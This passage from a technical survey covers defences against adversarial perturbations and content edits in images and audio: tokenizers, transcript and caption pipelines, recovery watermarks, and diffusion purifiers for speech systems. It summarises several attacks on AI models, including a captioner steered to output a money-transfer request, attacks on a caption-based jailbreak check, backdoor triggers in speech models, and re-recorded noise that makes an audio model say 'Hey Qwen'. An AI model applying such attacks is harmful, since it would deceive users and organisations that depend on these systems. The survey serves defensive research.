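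Neighbouring codewords therefore seem to work like close synonyms. Replacing every codeword with a neighbour can leave the meaning intact, whereas replacing every letter in a message would make it unreadable. This also makes altered codes harder to correct than altered spellings, because an unexpected code may be harmless.

A tokenizer can also be safe for one use and unsafe for another. One of Loughzali and colleagues' attacks, with a budget of 2/255, reduced AUC almost to zero when a classifier read the decoded picture, but left it between 0.74 and 0.78 when the classifier read the codes. A different attack had the opposite effect on MedITok, reducing AUC to 0.24 on the codes but leaving it at 0.92 on the decoded picture.

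Training the tokenizer on attacked inputs helps. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained UniTok's encoder to give attacked pictures nearly the same representation as the originals, and left the rest of the model unchanged. At an attack strength of 2/255, this raised average accuracy from 0% to 65.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 84.1% to 77.8%. Zhang and colleagues similarly trained a speech tokenizer to reconstruct clean speech from noisy or attacked recordings.

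These gains come from adversarial training, since the original tokenizers also rounded their inputs but had little protection. The gains may depend on the attack used in training. When Loughzali and colleagues adapted the method to their own attack and trained on 128 medical images, it resisted that attack but failed against attacks with different goals.

### Passing on only the words

A more drastic conversion gives the model a transcript, a caption or the characters recognised in a picture instead of the original signal. A perturbation can then affect the model only by changing the words. The system can also apply the text defences described earlier, and a person can read exactly what the model received.

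The cost is whatever the words leave out. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the loss for speech as

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

*A* is the audio, *T* is the transcript, and *Y* is the correct answer to the task. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The difference is close to zero for a task such as identifying the topic of a news story. It should be larger for detecting sarcasm, because "great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic depending on the tone.

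Billa compared a pipeline of Whisper and a text model with four models that take in speech directly. On tasks where the words should be enough, the pipeline matched or beat all three open speech models. On sentiment analysis, for example, it scored 88.5%, and they scored 82.0% to 85.3%. It also held up better in background chatter, although this was ordinary noise and not an attack.

Tone made less difference than expected. On sarcasm, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1% from the audio and the pipeline scored 60.0% from the transcript. On emotion, the two were almost level, at 51.9% and 51.8%. One reason may be that speech models don't make full use of the audio. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) finds that audio language models often encode a speaker's tone internally but don't use it when they answer. Using a transcript will probably sacrifice more accuracy as models get better at using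 tone.

Some tasks are impossible without the original signal. A bank that identifies customers by voice can't do so from a transcript. Character recognition can lose the layout of a page, so a model that receives the text of an invoice may get three amounts with no indication of which is the total. A caption leaves out anything in the picture the captioner didn't mention.

A system can describe in words some of what a transcript leaves out. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes a system for crisis hotlines that transcribes each call and has a speech model add written notes on how the caller sounds. A language model then uses both to assess how severe the crisis is. But the speech model still processes the original audio, so an attacker could target the notes as well as the transcript.

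### The converter becomes the target

Transcribing speech still leaves a system open to attacks on speech recognition. In Prescott and colleagues' test, the attack corrupted the transcript itself. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, notes that attacks can also suppress a recogniser's output, which would leave a filter that reads only the transcript with little or nothing to check. Shen suggests a low-pass filter, which removes high-pitched sound, as a possible defence.

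Even an accidental error can mislead the model that reads the transcript. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" in background noise, and the text model chose the wrong object and action. A model that processed the speech directly could often identify the intended command. But it was less reliable on exact words, and in one case it replaced "rap" with "rock", whereas a correct transcript led to the right answer.

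Captioners have the same weakness. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed 7 of an image's 577 patches and made captioning models produce the attacker's chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, with full access to an image model, made it caption a street scene with a request to transfer money to a numbered account.

A text defence can't repair such a caption, because the sentence is fluent and correctly spelt. The changed bitcoin amount posed the same problem, but here the attacker can replace the whole sentence. Only the picture shows that the caption is false, and the text model doesn't receive the picture.

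ECSO is a safety method that converts a picture into a text caption so that a language model can check the request for harmful content. Tests of it have given mixed results. *Tit-for-Tat* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that ECSO failed against the paper's attacks because the captions were unreliable and the language model was easy to manipulate. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks aimed at the caption-based check weakened its effect but did not eliminate it. The paper does not claim that the check is a robust defence.

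## The case that edits can be undone only with stored information

Purifiers, codecs and transcripts can only work with what is left in the altered file. A faint perturbation leaves nearly all of the original intact, but an edit removes part of it. If someone swaps a face or pastes a parked car over a pedestrian, there may be no trace of the original pixels in that region. Researchers who take the fourth view conclude that the missing part has to come from data hidden in the file before release or from a separate copy.

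### Why the edited picture is not enough

Divide the original picture into the region that the edit will replace, *F*, and the surroundings, *B*. The edited picture consists of *B* and some new content, *G*. Suppose the person making the edit deletes the region and has an image generator fill it, using only the surroundings and a written request that doesn't depend on what was there. Then

$$p(F \mid B, G) = p(F \mid B)$$

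The new content gives no evidence about which of the possible originals it replaced. The lost region can be inferred only from its surroundings and prior knowledge of what pictures usually look like, just as if a patch had been stuck over it.

Stored data helps, but only in proportion to its size. Suppose a photograph showed a phone, a wallet, keys or glasses on a café table, all equally likely, and someone has replaced the object with a cup. Each candidate still has a 25% chance, however closely a defender studies the cup. A hidden message of two bits could identify the object, because two bits have four possible values, while one bit could only narrow four candidates to two. In general, for a stored message *M* of *n* bits,

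$$H(F \mid B, M) \ge H(F \mid B) - n$$

where *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty measured in bits.

The argument assumes that the new content doesn't depend on the old, but sometimes it does. A face swap usually copies the pose and expression of the face it replaces, so the new face gives some information about the old one. In *Beyond Detection*, Chen and Lu (2026) describe DFREC, which uses no hidden data and learns to rebuild pictures by training on pairs of original and altered images. They object that it requires knowing the edited region and the type of edit. The surroundings of an edit can also reveal a lot about what was there, as with a partly covered stop sign. The claim that undoing edits requires stored information is therefore too strong for predictable content, but it holds for details that could easily have been different.

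Text has the same limit. If someone deletes "The tenant may leave after giving 30 days' notice" from a lease, no language model can determine from the remaining clauses whether the period was 30 days or 60. "ßitcöin" and a faintly perturbed photograph, however, retain much of the information in their originals. The important difference is between distorting content and replacing it, and both can happen in any medium. Synonym swaps fall in between, because each new word gives some information about the old one, but several old words could have led to it.

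### What a generator puts in the gap

An image generator can fill a gap convincingly, but it bases the content on what usually appears in such places. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that once a restorer is as accurate as its level of realism allows, it can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. Accuracy here means low *distortion*, the average difference between restored pictures and their originals. Realism, which the paper calls *perceptual quality*, has the same sense as for compressed pictures, so it does not depend on how closely a picture matches its original. The proof covers any measure of distortion and any damage that rules out perfect recovery, including missing regions.

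Suppose the lost region contained a lamp that was either off (0) or on (1), with equal probability, and the surroundings don't indicate which.

| Restorer's output | Average squared error | Distance from natural pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Always half-lit (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dim or bright at random (0.25 or 0.75) | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Off or on at random (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

These values follow a formula proved in 2021, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

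$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

*D*(*P*) is the lowest average squared error possible at a distance *P* from natural pictures. *D*\* is the lowest error at any distance, and *P*\* is the distance of the restorer that achieves it. For the lamp, *D*\* is 0.25 and *P*\* is 0.5, so the lowest error possible with perfect realism is 0.25 + 0.5², or 0.5. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires an error of more than double *D*\*.

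The half-lit lamp corresponds to the blur that restorers produce when they average over possible originals. The realistic restorer avoids the blur but gets the lamp wrong half the time, and viewers can't tell from its output when it has done so. That may not matter in a holiday photograph, but a visible blur is arguably safer than a convincing guess in a picture used as evidence.

Blau and Michaeli found the same conflict when they compared 16 programs that enlarge small photographs. No program was both the most accurate and the most realistic. The most realistic ones had root-mean-square errors nearly 1.4 times the lowest, or about double the squared error. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) adds a third quantity to the trade-off, the number of bits stored, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a small copy of a picture.

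### How much a file can hold

Suppose an edit replaces a quarter of a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels. The 65,536 lost pixels took up about 1.57 million bits, at 24 bits each. The owner can't know in advance which quarter will be replaced, so the stored copy has to cover the whole picture. Even a coarse copy, at 0.25 bits per pixel, takes 65,536 bits.

Watermarks that identify a picture's owner typically hold about a hundred bits, so the coarse copy is roughly 650 times too large for them. *Mask Image Watermarking* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses messages of 32, 64 and 128 bits. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) uses 32, trading capacity for robustness, and its method can read the message from a tenth of a 256 by 256 pixel picture.

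A picture file can hold much more hidden data if nobody processes it afterwards. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 colour values, and changing the lowest bit of a value shifts it by only one brightness level. But Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, explain that JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, where invisible data is easiest to hide.

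The designs studied give each piece of the message its own square block, with messages of 64 to 16,384 bits. In a 512 by 512 pixel picture with one bit per block, the blocks would be 64 pixels wide for a 64-bit message but only 4 pixels wide for a 16,384-bit one. Compression destroys the signal in small blocks more easily, and a smaller shift of the picture can make the decoder read the wrong block.

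The useful measure is therefore how much information survives. *Video Seal* (2024) estimates this by treating each hidden bit as a noisy channel. If the decoder misreads each of *n* bits with probability *p*, the surviving information is

$$n\,\big[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

Chen and Lu give figures for their own 1,024-bit mark and for an older scheme that hides half a bit per colour value, or 98,304 bits in a 256 by 256 picture. After JPEG compression at quality 70, the decoder read 50.5% of the older scheme's bits correctly, barely better than guessing, so only about 8 bits of information survived. Accuracy for their own mark was 99.2% after the same compression, so about 957 bits survived, more than 100 times as many.

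### Early recovery watermarks

Early recovery watermarks, also called self-embedding schemes, divide a picture into small blocks. For each block, the program calculates a check value and a compressed copy, such as the block's average colour, and writes the copy into the lowest bits of a different block. If a block fails its check, the program replaces it with the stored copy. According to *From Image to Imuge* (2021), the early versions stored either frequency coefficients or a copy with fewer colours, and could recover only rough content.

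An edit may also destroy both a block and the block that holds its copy, which researchers call the coincidence problem. If an edit covers a quarter of the picture and the program placed the copies at random, about a quarter of the edited blocks lose their copies. *TRLG* (2018) describes a scheme that stores two versions of the content. With two independently placed copies, only about a sixteenth of the edited blocks would lose both, but the extra copy takes up more space. Other schemes calculate recovery data from several regions and share it between them, so that no block depends on a single location.

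These schemes can work well on a file that hasn't been compressed or resized. They are much less useful for pictures on social media, because ordinary processing destroys the recovery data even if the picture is unedited.

### Hiding a picture inside itself

Neural networks can hide one picture inside another. Many are *invertible networks*, which can run backwards to extract the hidden picture. The extracted copy is only approximate, because one picture has to carry the content of two.

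Kim and Seo (2025), in *Robust Image Self-Recovery against Tampering using Watermark Generation with Pixel Shuffling*, explain why hiding a picture directly inside itself doesn't work. Invertible networks store each part of the hidden picture close to the matching part of the visible one, so replacing a face in the visible picture also damages the hidden copy of that face.

The ReImage system shuffles the hidden copy before embedding it. Unshuffling the extracted copy scatters the damage across the picture as small specks, and a second network repairs each speck using the intact pixels around it. Shifting the hidden copy sideways would work less well, because the damage would stay in one large patch. An earlier system, W-RAE, used a coarse shuffle on a 2 by 2 grid and failed when an edit covered both a region and the place that held its copy.

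Fine shuffling makes a picture look like noise, which is hard to hide, so Kim and Seo train another network to prepare a version of the picture that stays smooth after shuffling. A final network marks the edited pixels in the received picture, and ReImage replaces only those.

### Storing a short code

Chen and Lu store much less and use a generative model to supply the missing detail. Their program converts the whole picture into discrete codes, ranging from coarse to fine scales, and hides only the coarsest. If each code takes 12 bits, a 1,024-bit mark has room for 85. Ordinary tokenizers put most of the meaning into the fine codes, so Chen and Lu randomly dropped the fine ones during training to force the coarse codes to represent the main content.

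After an edit, the program reads the stored codes and locates the edited region. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the missing fine codes, and the program uses these predictions only inside that region.

Chen and Lu used Stable Diffusion to replace objects in ImageNet photographs, then tried to restore them. They measured success by using each restored picture to search the dataset for the most similar original. The table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better.

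| Method | Search returns the true original first | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| RePaint, a generator with no stored data | 25.7% | 19.0 dB |
| Stored code | 76.8% | 24.7 dB |
| Stored code and predicted detail | 87.4% | 23.6 dB |

This is good evidence for the value of stored data, although RePaint dates from 2022 and a newer generator might do better. The predicted detail made the pictures easier to match but slightly less accurate, raising the typical pixel error from about 15 brightness levels to 17. This resembles the trade-off between realism and accuracy, and it means some of the restored detail is invented. A restored photograph of a bird, for example, may show the right species with the wrong feather pattern.

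Recovery marks also create a new risk, because an attacker who could write a false code could make the defence "restore" something that was never there. Chen and Lu tested an attack that averages many marked pictures to estimate the mark, then copies it onto another picture. When the attack averaged 100 pictures, the forged marks had a bit accuracy of 92% to 96% if the mark didn't depend on the picture's content. Chen and Lu's codes do depend on the content, and accuracy for them was about 51%, close to random guessing. The test doesn't cover an attacker who has the marking program and can mark the edited picture again.

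### Hiding a face in the background

*RecoverMark* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) saves space by protecting only the face. The program cuts out the face, compresses it and hides it in the background. The paper's example is surveillance footage shown in court, where someone may replace the suspect's face but can't visibly change the room behind it, because a judge could compare the footage with the real room.

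The attacker can still process the background in ways that people don't notice. An and colleagues therefore trained the program to recover the face after compression, noise, blurring and a *regeneration attack*, in which a generative model redraws the whole picture. They had to introduce regeneration first, because the program didn't learn to withstand it when it came later in training.

The program locates an edit by extracting the hidden face and comparing it with the visible one. It marks pixels that differ by more than a set threshold as edited, and the extracted face shows what was there before.

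An and colleagues compared RecoverMark with Imuge+, an earlier neural system that hides a copy of a picture within the picture itself. They used Stable Diffusion to replace parts of celebrity portraits and applied one of six attacks on the watermark. The table gives the PSNR of the recovered content.

| Attack on the watermark | Imuge+ | RecoverMark |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | 12.0 dB | 22.6 dB |
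| Removal of patches | 22.7 dB | 17.2 dB |
| Random noise | 18.3 dB | 23.4 dB |
| JPEG compression | 21.5 dB | 23.7 dB |
| Blurring | 13.9 dB | 21.1 dB |
| Lattice attack, not used in training | 17.6 dB | 23.3 dB |

RecoverMark did better in every test except patch removal, which probably destroys parts of the background where the face is stored. But a PSNR of 23 dB means a typical error of about 18 brightness levels. In the five tests other than patch removal, its recovered faces scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on multiscale SSIM. Neither metric measures whether a witness or a face recogniser would identify the right person, which would matter most in court.

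Recovery also drops clearly in close-ups where the face fills more than about 60% of the picture. An and colleagues used general attacks, not ones designed using RecoverMark's own networks. These results may overstate how well the hidden face would survive an attacker with a copy of the program, given how much informed attackers lowered purifiers' scores.

### Finding an edit without restoring it

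Many protective watermarks can find an edit but can't undo it. *EditGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) hides a plain blue picture and a 64-bit copyright message in a photograph. An edit to the photograph damages the blue picture in the same place, so the program extracts the picture and marks every pixel that differs from plain blue by more than a threshold.

This works very well if the rest of the photograph is intact. Pixel-level F1 was 0.966 on edits made with Stable Diffusion and 0.896 on face swaps. JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered the Stable Diffusion score only to 0.920. But the blue picture is the same for every photograph and contains nothing about the original, so EditGuard can establish that someone replaced a face but not whose face was there.

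EditGuard can also mistake ordinary damage for an edit, since a change in brightness can alter the hidden picture. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniGuard*, train a network to distinguish edits from ordinary damage using both the extracted picture and the received photograph. The network doesn't need an exact copy of the hidden picture, so OmniGuard can hide a natural picture that is less visible than a plain blue one. OmniGuard still only maps where the photograph was edited and doesn't recover the missing content.

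An and colleagues found that regeneration defeats both EditGuard and OmniGuard. In the Stable Diffusion test, F1 after regeneration was 0.176 for EditGuard and 0.064 for OmniGuard, compared with 0.721 for RecoverMark. But OmniGuard did much better than RecoverMark after patch removal, scoring 0.911 against 0.569.

### Editors that regenerate the whole picture

Many AI editors change the whole picture even when the user selects only a small part. They compress the picture into an internal code, edit the code and decode the result. This changes the background's pixel values even though it looks the same. A watermark reader may then be unable to distinguish the edit from the redrawn background.

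Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReliaGuard* by saving each edit in two forms. One was the editor's complete output, and the other was the protected original with only the edited region pasted in. They scored each program by the overlap between the region it marked and the true edit, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Program | Edit pasted onto original | Editor's complete output |
|---|---|---|
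| EditGuard | 81.8% | 16.0% |
| OmniGuard | 86.0% | 0.5% |
| ReliaGuard | 95.0% | 85.7% |

On complete outputs, EditGuard marked the entire picture as edited, so its 16% score is the average share of the picture that the edits covered. OmniGuard marked almost nothing.

To make its hidden signal survive the editor's compression, ReliaGuard adjusts the picture in small steps before release until the signal is strong both in the picture and in a version that an autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt. Its reader then looks for places where the signal is weak compared with the background. Small edits are still harder to outline, and the overlap on complete outputs fell to 75.7% for edits covering 3% of the picture.

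ReliaGuard's stronger signal is also more visible. Its protected pictures had a PSNR of 32.7 dB, which means pixels typically changed by about 6 brightness levels, whereas OmniGuard's changes were closer to one level. Even with this larger change, ReliaGuard stores only a 16-bit identifier and the signal for locating edits, so it has no copy of the lost content.

Recovery would be harder still because a system that replaces only the edited region would leave the redrawn background in place. The result might have the original meaning but not the original pixels. Bistroń and Piotrowski add that regeneration attacks get stronger as generative models improve, without extra effort from the attacker. Diffusion purifiers redraw pictures similarly, so they can remove watermarks too.

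### Audio and video

The neural systems for audio and video that these papers describe also locate edits without restoring them. Zhang and colleagues' OmniGuard paper cites AudioSeal, which can identify edited audio down to individual waveform samples. Chen and Lu describe VideoShield, which watermarks a video as a model generates it and later uses the watermark to locate edits across frames. EditGuard leaves audio and video for future work.

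The storage needed for speech depends on what counts as recovery. Five seconds of speech, recorded at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, take up 1.28 million bits. A neural codec running at 1,500 bits per second would need 7,500 bits. The words alone, at about 70 characters of 8 bits each, would need 560 bits. A watermark too small to hold the speaker's voice might therefore still hold the text of a deleted sentence.

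Video has more room for hidden data, but compression makes it hard to preserve. Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that video codecs adapt to the content, so the same quality setting damages some pictures more than others. In the designs they tested, training the decoder on compressed pictures made it less accurate, even at the compression settings used in training. They attribute this to damage that occurs before the decoder receives the picture, so a better decoder alone wouldn't solve the problem.

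### Looking up the original

A file can point to a backup stored elsewhere instead of containing one. A registry could store the original and give it a number, which the owner hides in the released copy. A 32-bit number can distinguish about 4.3 billion pictures, and hiding it takes far less space than hiding even a coarse copy. The registry can also return the exact original, which the recovery watermarks described above can't do.

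Identifiers can survive severe edits. Hu and colleagues report almost 100% accuracy when only 5% of a picture still carries the watermark. But making them reliable takes extra space. ReliaGuard encodes its 16-bit identifier as 96 bits so that it can correct errors. It accepted the correct identifier for 99.7% of complete editor outputs, and for 85.4% after further processing such as compression and resizing.

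Provenance records are another way to find an original. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity publishes a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin and editing history. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that this information is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website removes it. A watermark can survive those steps and lead back to the record, so they regard the two methods as complementary. But a watermark that carries only a short identifier is useless if the registry that holds the records shuts down, while a recovery watermark still works.

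A registry can also search by *fingerprint*, a short description calculated from the picture's content that changes little under ordinary processing. This requires no hidden data, so it can work for pictures that nobody marked before release. But a large edit may change the fingerprint too much to match, and two photographs taken a second apart may have nearly the same fingerprint.

All these methods work only if someone saved the original. Without it, a similarity search may still return a convincing match. When Chen and Lu removed the originals from their dataset, their best method's top result showed the same kind of object only 49.7% of the time. A registry therefore needs a strict test for accepting a match, or it may return the wrong picture as the original.

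## What must survive when audio is cleaned

If a registry returns the exact original, any system can use it. A purifier returns only an estimate, and whether it is good enough depends on what the next system uses it for. Audio is the clearest case, because one recording carries words, the speaker's identity and traces of how it was made.

Suppose a fraudster phones a bank with a clone of a customer's voice and asks for a transfer of £500. The fraudster has also added a perturbation to mislead the bank's software. The bank's speech recogniser needs the words, its speaker verifier needs the features that distinguish one voice from another, and its deepfake detector needs the faint traces that the voice generator left. Call one of these programs *T*, the call before the perturbation *x*, the received call *y* and the purifier *r*. The purifier has done enough for that program if

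$$T(r(y)) = T(x)$$

A purifier that rebuilt the sentence in a perfectly natural voice would meet this condition for the recogniser, but it would remove everything the detector is meant to find. Converting the call to text would do the same.

### Obstacles that images don't have

Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a five-second sentence has 80,000 values, about 26 times as many as a 32 by 32 colour picture. Recordings also vary in length, while an image diffusion model works on pictures of a fixed size.

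Many audio systems first turn the waveform into a *spectrogram*, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A defender can cut this chart into squares and clean them with an image diffusion model. But the chart leaves out the phase, each wave's position in its cycle, which the defender needs to turn the chart back into sound. Two of the purifiers described below reuse the phase of the received recording, so any changes the attacker made to it probably survive.

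People also hear some changes less well than others, because a loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. An attacker can therefore hide a larger perturbation under a loud vowel than in a pause. A budget that allows the same change to every sample doesn't account for this.

Masking could also defeat a promising way of cleaning speech. Speech has most of its energy in a few frequency bands at any moment, so a defence can suppress the rest. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) does this to remove *backdoor triggers*, sounds that an attacker plants in a model's training data so that the model later gives the attacker's answer when its input contains them. A small network estimates where speech is louder than the trigger and suppresses the other parts of the spectrogram. This works only if the speech and the trigger mostly occupy different parts. A perturbation hidden under loud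 speech would be in the parts that the defence keeps.

Finally, an attack may have to work when played aloud. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each alter the sound, and together they can stop a perturbation from working even if it succeeds when the file is fed directly to the model.

### Words: from single digits to sentences

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, adapted DiffPure to speech. Their purifier, AudioPure, adds a little noise to the waveform and removes it with a diffusion model trained on audio. They tested it on recordings of single spoken digits, against an attack that could change each sample by up to 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

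Without a defence, the classifier recognised 100% of the unattacked digits and 1% of the attacked ones. With AudioPure, it recognised 97% of the unattacked digits and 84% of the attacked ones, even though the attacker knew how the purifier worked. Under the same attack, it recognised 71% with adversarial training and 1% with simple treatments such as smoothing and low-pass filtering.

The 84% may be too high. Wu and colleagues calculated the attack's gradients with the adjoint method, which had overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 25 points. AudioPure normally takes only three denoising steps, so a test with exact gradients should require fairly little compute.

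They also tried cleaning the spectrogram with an image-style diffusion model. Clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 99%. But against an attack that limited the overall size of the change, robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 84% for cleaning the waveform. They suggest that the spectrogram contains too little of the original information. So a method that works on images may not work as well on spectrograms.

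The right amount of cleaning depends on the size of the perturbation. This table gives the share of attacked digits recognised under a shorter version of the attack:

| Diffusion steps | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.008 | Budget 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| 10 | 67% | 68% | 63% |

One cleaning step is the best choice against the smallest perturbation but useless against the largest. With ten steps, accuracy hardly depends on the size of the perturbation, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the cleaning itself, which has started to erase the digit.

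In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to sentences of about five seconds. In one example, a perturbation made a recogniser transcribe "To many experts, this trend is inevitable" as "call my mom". Gentle cleaning left some of the perturbation, while aggressive cleaning removed most of it but damaged the formants, the bands of energy that distinguish one vowel from another.

They chose the cleaning strength by minimising

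$$\mathrm{CER}(\text{cleaned}, \text{original}) - 0.1 \times \mathrm{CER}(\text{noised}, \text{target})$$

Character error rate (CER) is like word error rate but counts characters. The first term measures how far the cleaned recording's transcript is from the original sentence. The second rewards a setting if adding noise moves the transcript away from the attacker's phrase. The second term has a small weight, so recovering the sentence matters much more than merely breaking the attack.

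WavePurifier cleans three frequency bands separately. In its general setting, it uses 56 diffusion steps below 2 kHz and 40 in each of the two higher bands. It also works better with larger pieces of spectrogram, presumably because they contain more of the surrounding speech. With an extra noise-reduction step at the end, its average character error rate against an attack by Carlini and Wagner was about 10%, or about four wrong characters in a 40-character sentence. Those errors could be harmless, or they could change a name. Guo and colleagues count any rate below 25% as a success, partly because automatic correction can repair some of the errors.

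These attacks targeted the recogniser and didn't account for the purifier. The attack that limited the audibility of its perturbation was the easiest to undo. At the best settings for each attack, the character error rate was 4.8% for this one and 20.7% for Carlini and Wagner's. But the two attacks targeted different recognisers, so the result doesn't establish that inaudible perturbations are generally easier to remove.

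Later work addressed both accuracy and speed. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) found that a pretrained diffusion model could completely stop attacks on whole sentences but made the recogniser worse on clean speech. *DualPure* (2024) disrupts the perturbation in the waveform, then cleans the frequency features with a diffusion model, and is meant to run in real time. Other researchers have put neural codecs in front of speech recognisers, with the mixed results described earlier.

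### Stopping a command without recovering speech

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested their noise on the audio language model Qwen2-Audio after playing it through a laptop speaker and recording it with a phone. Noise designed without playback in mind never worked after re-recording. When they designed it with random time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands, the re-recorded version made the model output "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs.

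They then altered the prepared noise before it reached the model. The table gives the attack's success rate:

| Treatment | Original file | Re-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, four lower bitrates | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, highest bitrate | 50% | 0% |

Re-recording alone didn't stop the prepared attack, but it seems to have weakened the perturbation enough that a small further change stopped the attack. This is encouraging for defending voice assistants, since most of them receive sound through a microphone.

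The test provides little evidence about recovery, however. The researchers tried these treatments only on "Hey Qwen" and didn't redesign the noise to survive them. The recordings also contained no speech under the noise, so there were no words to recover, and a defence that replaced every recording with silence would have scored perfectly. Nor did the test measure how the treatments affect ordinary speech, which a useful assistant must still understand.

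### Identity: robust to what, and at what cost to the words?

A speaker verifier has to recognise a voice whatever the person says. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* first tested which part of AudioPure protects the verifier. The full purifier reduced the equal error rate on attacked recordings from 69.35% to 3.85%. Adding AudioPure's noise without removing it gave 4.05% in about a tenth of the time. Leaving out the noise as well returned the rate to 69.35%.

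PnP is a purifier that adds noise to a recording and can skip the denoising. A network predicts noise suited to each recording, and PnP mixes it with random noise before adding it. During training, an unchanged speaker verifier compares the result with the clean recording, and the network learns to keep the two voices similar for both attacked and unattacked speech.

The table compares several defences on the same verifier. The first three results are equal error rates. The word error rate compares transcripts of attacked recordings after cleaning with transcripts of the unattacked versions. The time includes the verifier's processing.

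| Defence | Unattacked | Attacked | Adaptive attack | Word error rate | Time for 10 seconds of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | 4.69% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 8.49% | 0.06 s |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.64% | 0.50 s |
| PnP, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 6.15% | 0.14 s |
| PnP, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 9.61% | 0.14 s |
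| PnP with a matched denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.80% | 0.17 s |

PnP is about three and a half times as fast as AudioPure, and with one step it does less harm to unattacked recordings. A version of AudioPure that chooses the amount of noise for each recording took 10.85 seconds, longer than the audio itself.

The results against adaptive attacks limit the claim that noise provides most of the protection. Plain random noise protected the verifier about as well as AudioPure did against an attacker who ignored the defence, but it failed badly against one who took it into account. The adaptive attack used gradients through the whole system but apparently didn't average over the random noise, so a stronger attack might raise the other error rates too.

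Changes to a recording can affect speaker verification and word recognition differently. The attack ruined speaker verification but changed few words. AudioPure then restored most of the verifier's accuracy but nearly doubled the word error rate. If the bank used the cleaned call for both tasks, it would identify the customer more reliably but misunderstand more of the request.

Adding a denoiser trained on PnP's noise gave the fewest word errors of any defence in the table. It also made the recordings sound much better, raising PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, from 1.61 to 3.59. But it nearly doubled the equal error rate under the adaptive attack, so it was a poor choice for a verifier facing an informed attacker, even though it was the best one for a person listening to the call.

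The damage to words also depends on the recordings. The figures above come from speech collected from YouTube videos. On unattacked audiobook readings, AudioPure and PnP slightly lowered the word error rate, from 3.88% to between 3.1% and 3.3%. They still made the speech sound worse, with AudioPure reducing a predicted listener rating from 4.18 to 2.01.

### Traces: when the prior removes the evidence

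For deepfake detection, a better model of natural speech can make a purifier worse. A cloned voice may contain small artefacts that natural speech doesn't. A purifier whose model was trained only on natural speech will tend to remove those artefacts along with the perturbation, which makes the clone harder to detect.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* tries to avoid this in two ways. Its purifier, DGAP, uses a diffusion model trained on both genuine and synthetic speech, so its prior includes the artefacts. It also varies how strongly it cleans each recording, in three steps:

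1. DGAP lightly cleans a copy of the recording and measures how far the detector's "genuine" score falls.
2. It compares the fall with a threshold, set from the average and spread of the falls for unattacked recordings.
3. If the fall exceeds the threshold, DGAP strongly cleans the recording before the detector makes its decision. Otherwise the detector uses the original.

As an invented example, suppose that scores above 0 mean "genuine" and the threshold is 1. A fake recording scores −2, and light cleaning lowers this by only 0.2, to −2.2. A perturbation raises the same recording's score to 3, but light cleaning then lowers it by 4, to −1. DGAP would strongly clean only the attacked version. The method depends on the perturbation being more fragile than the artefacts, which is usually the case.

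The researchers tested DGAP on three detectors. These are the equal error rates for one of them, AASIST, with the middle column averaged over three non-adaptive attacks:

| Defence | Unattacked | Attacked | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 52.6% | 64.2% |
| Added noise | 9.8% | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| Rounding each sample | 4.1% | 5.5% | 16.7% |
| Same diffusion cleaning for all | 4.1% | 8.4% | 26.7% |
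| DGAP | 1.8% | 3.8% | 25.0% |

The adaptive test used a smaller set of recordings and only one type of attack. The figure for no defence comes from an ordinary attack because there was no purifier to adapt to.

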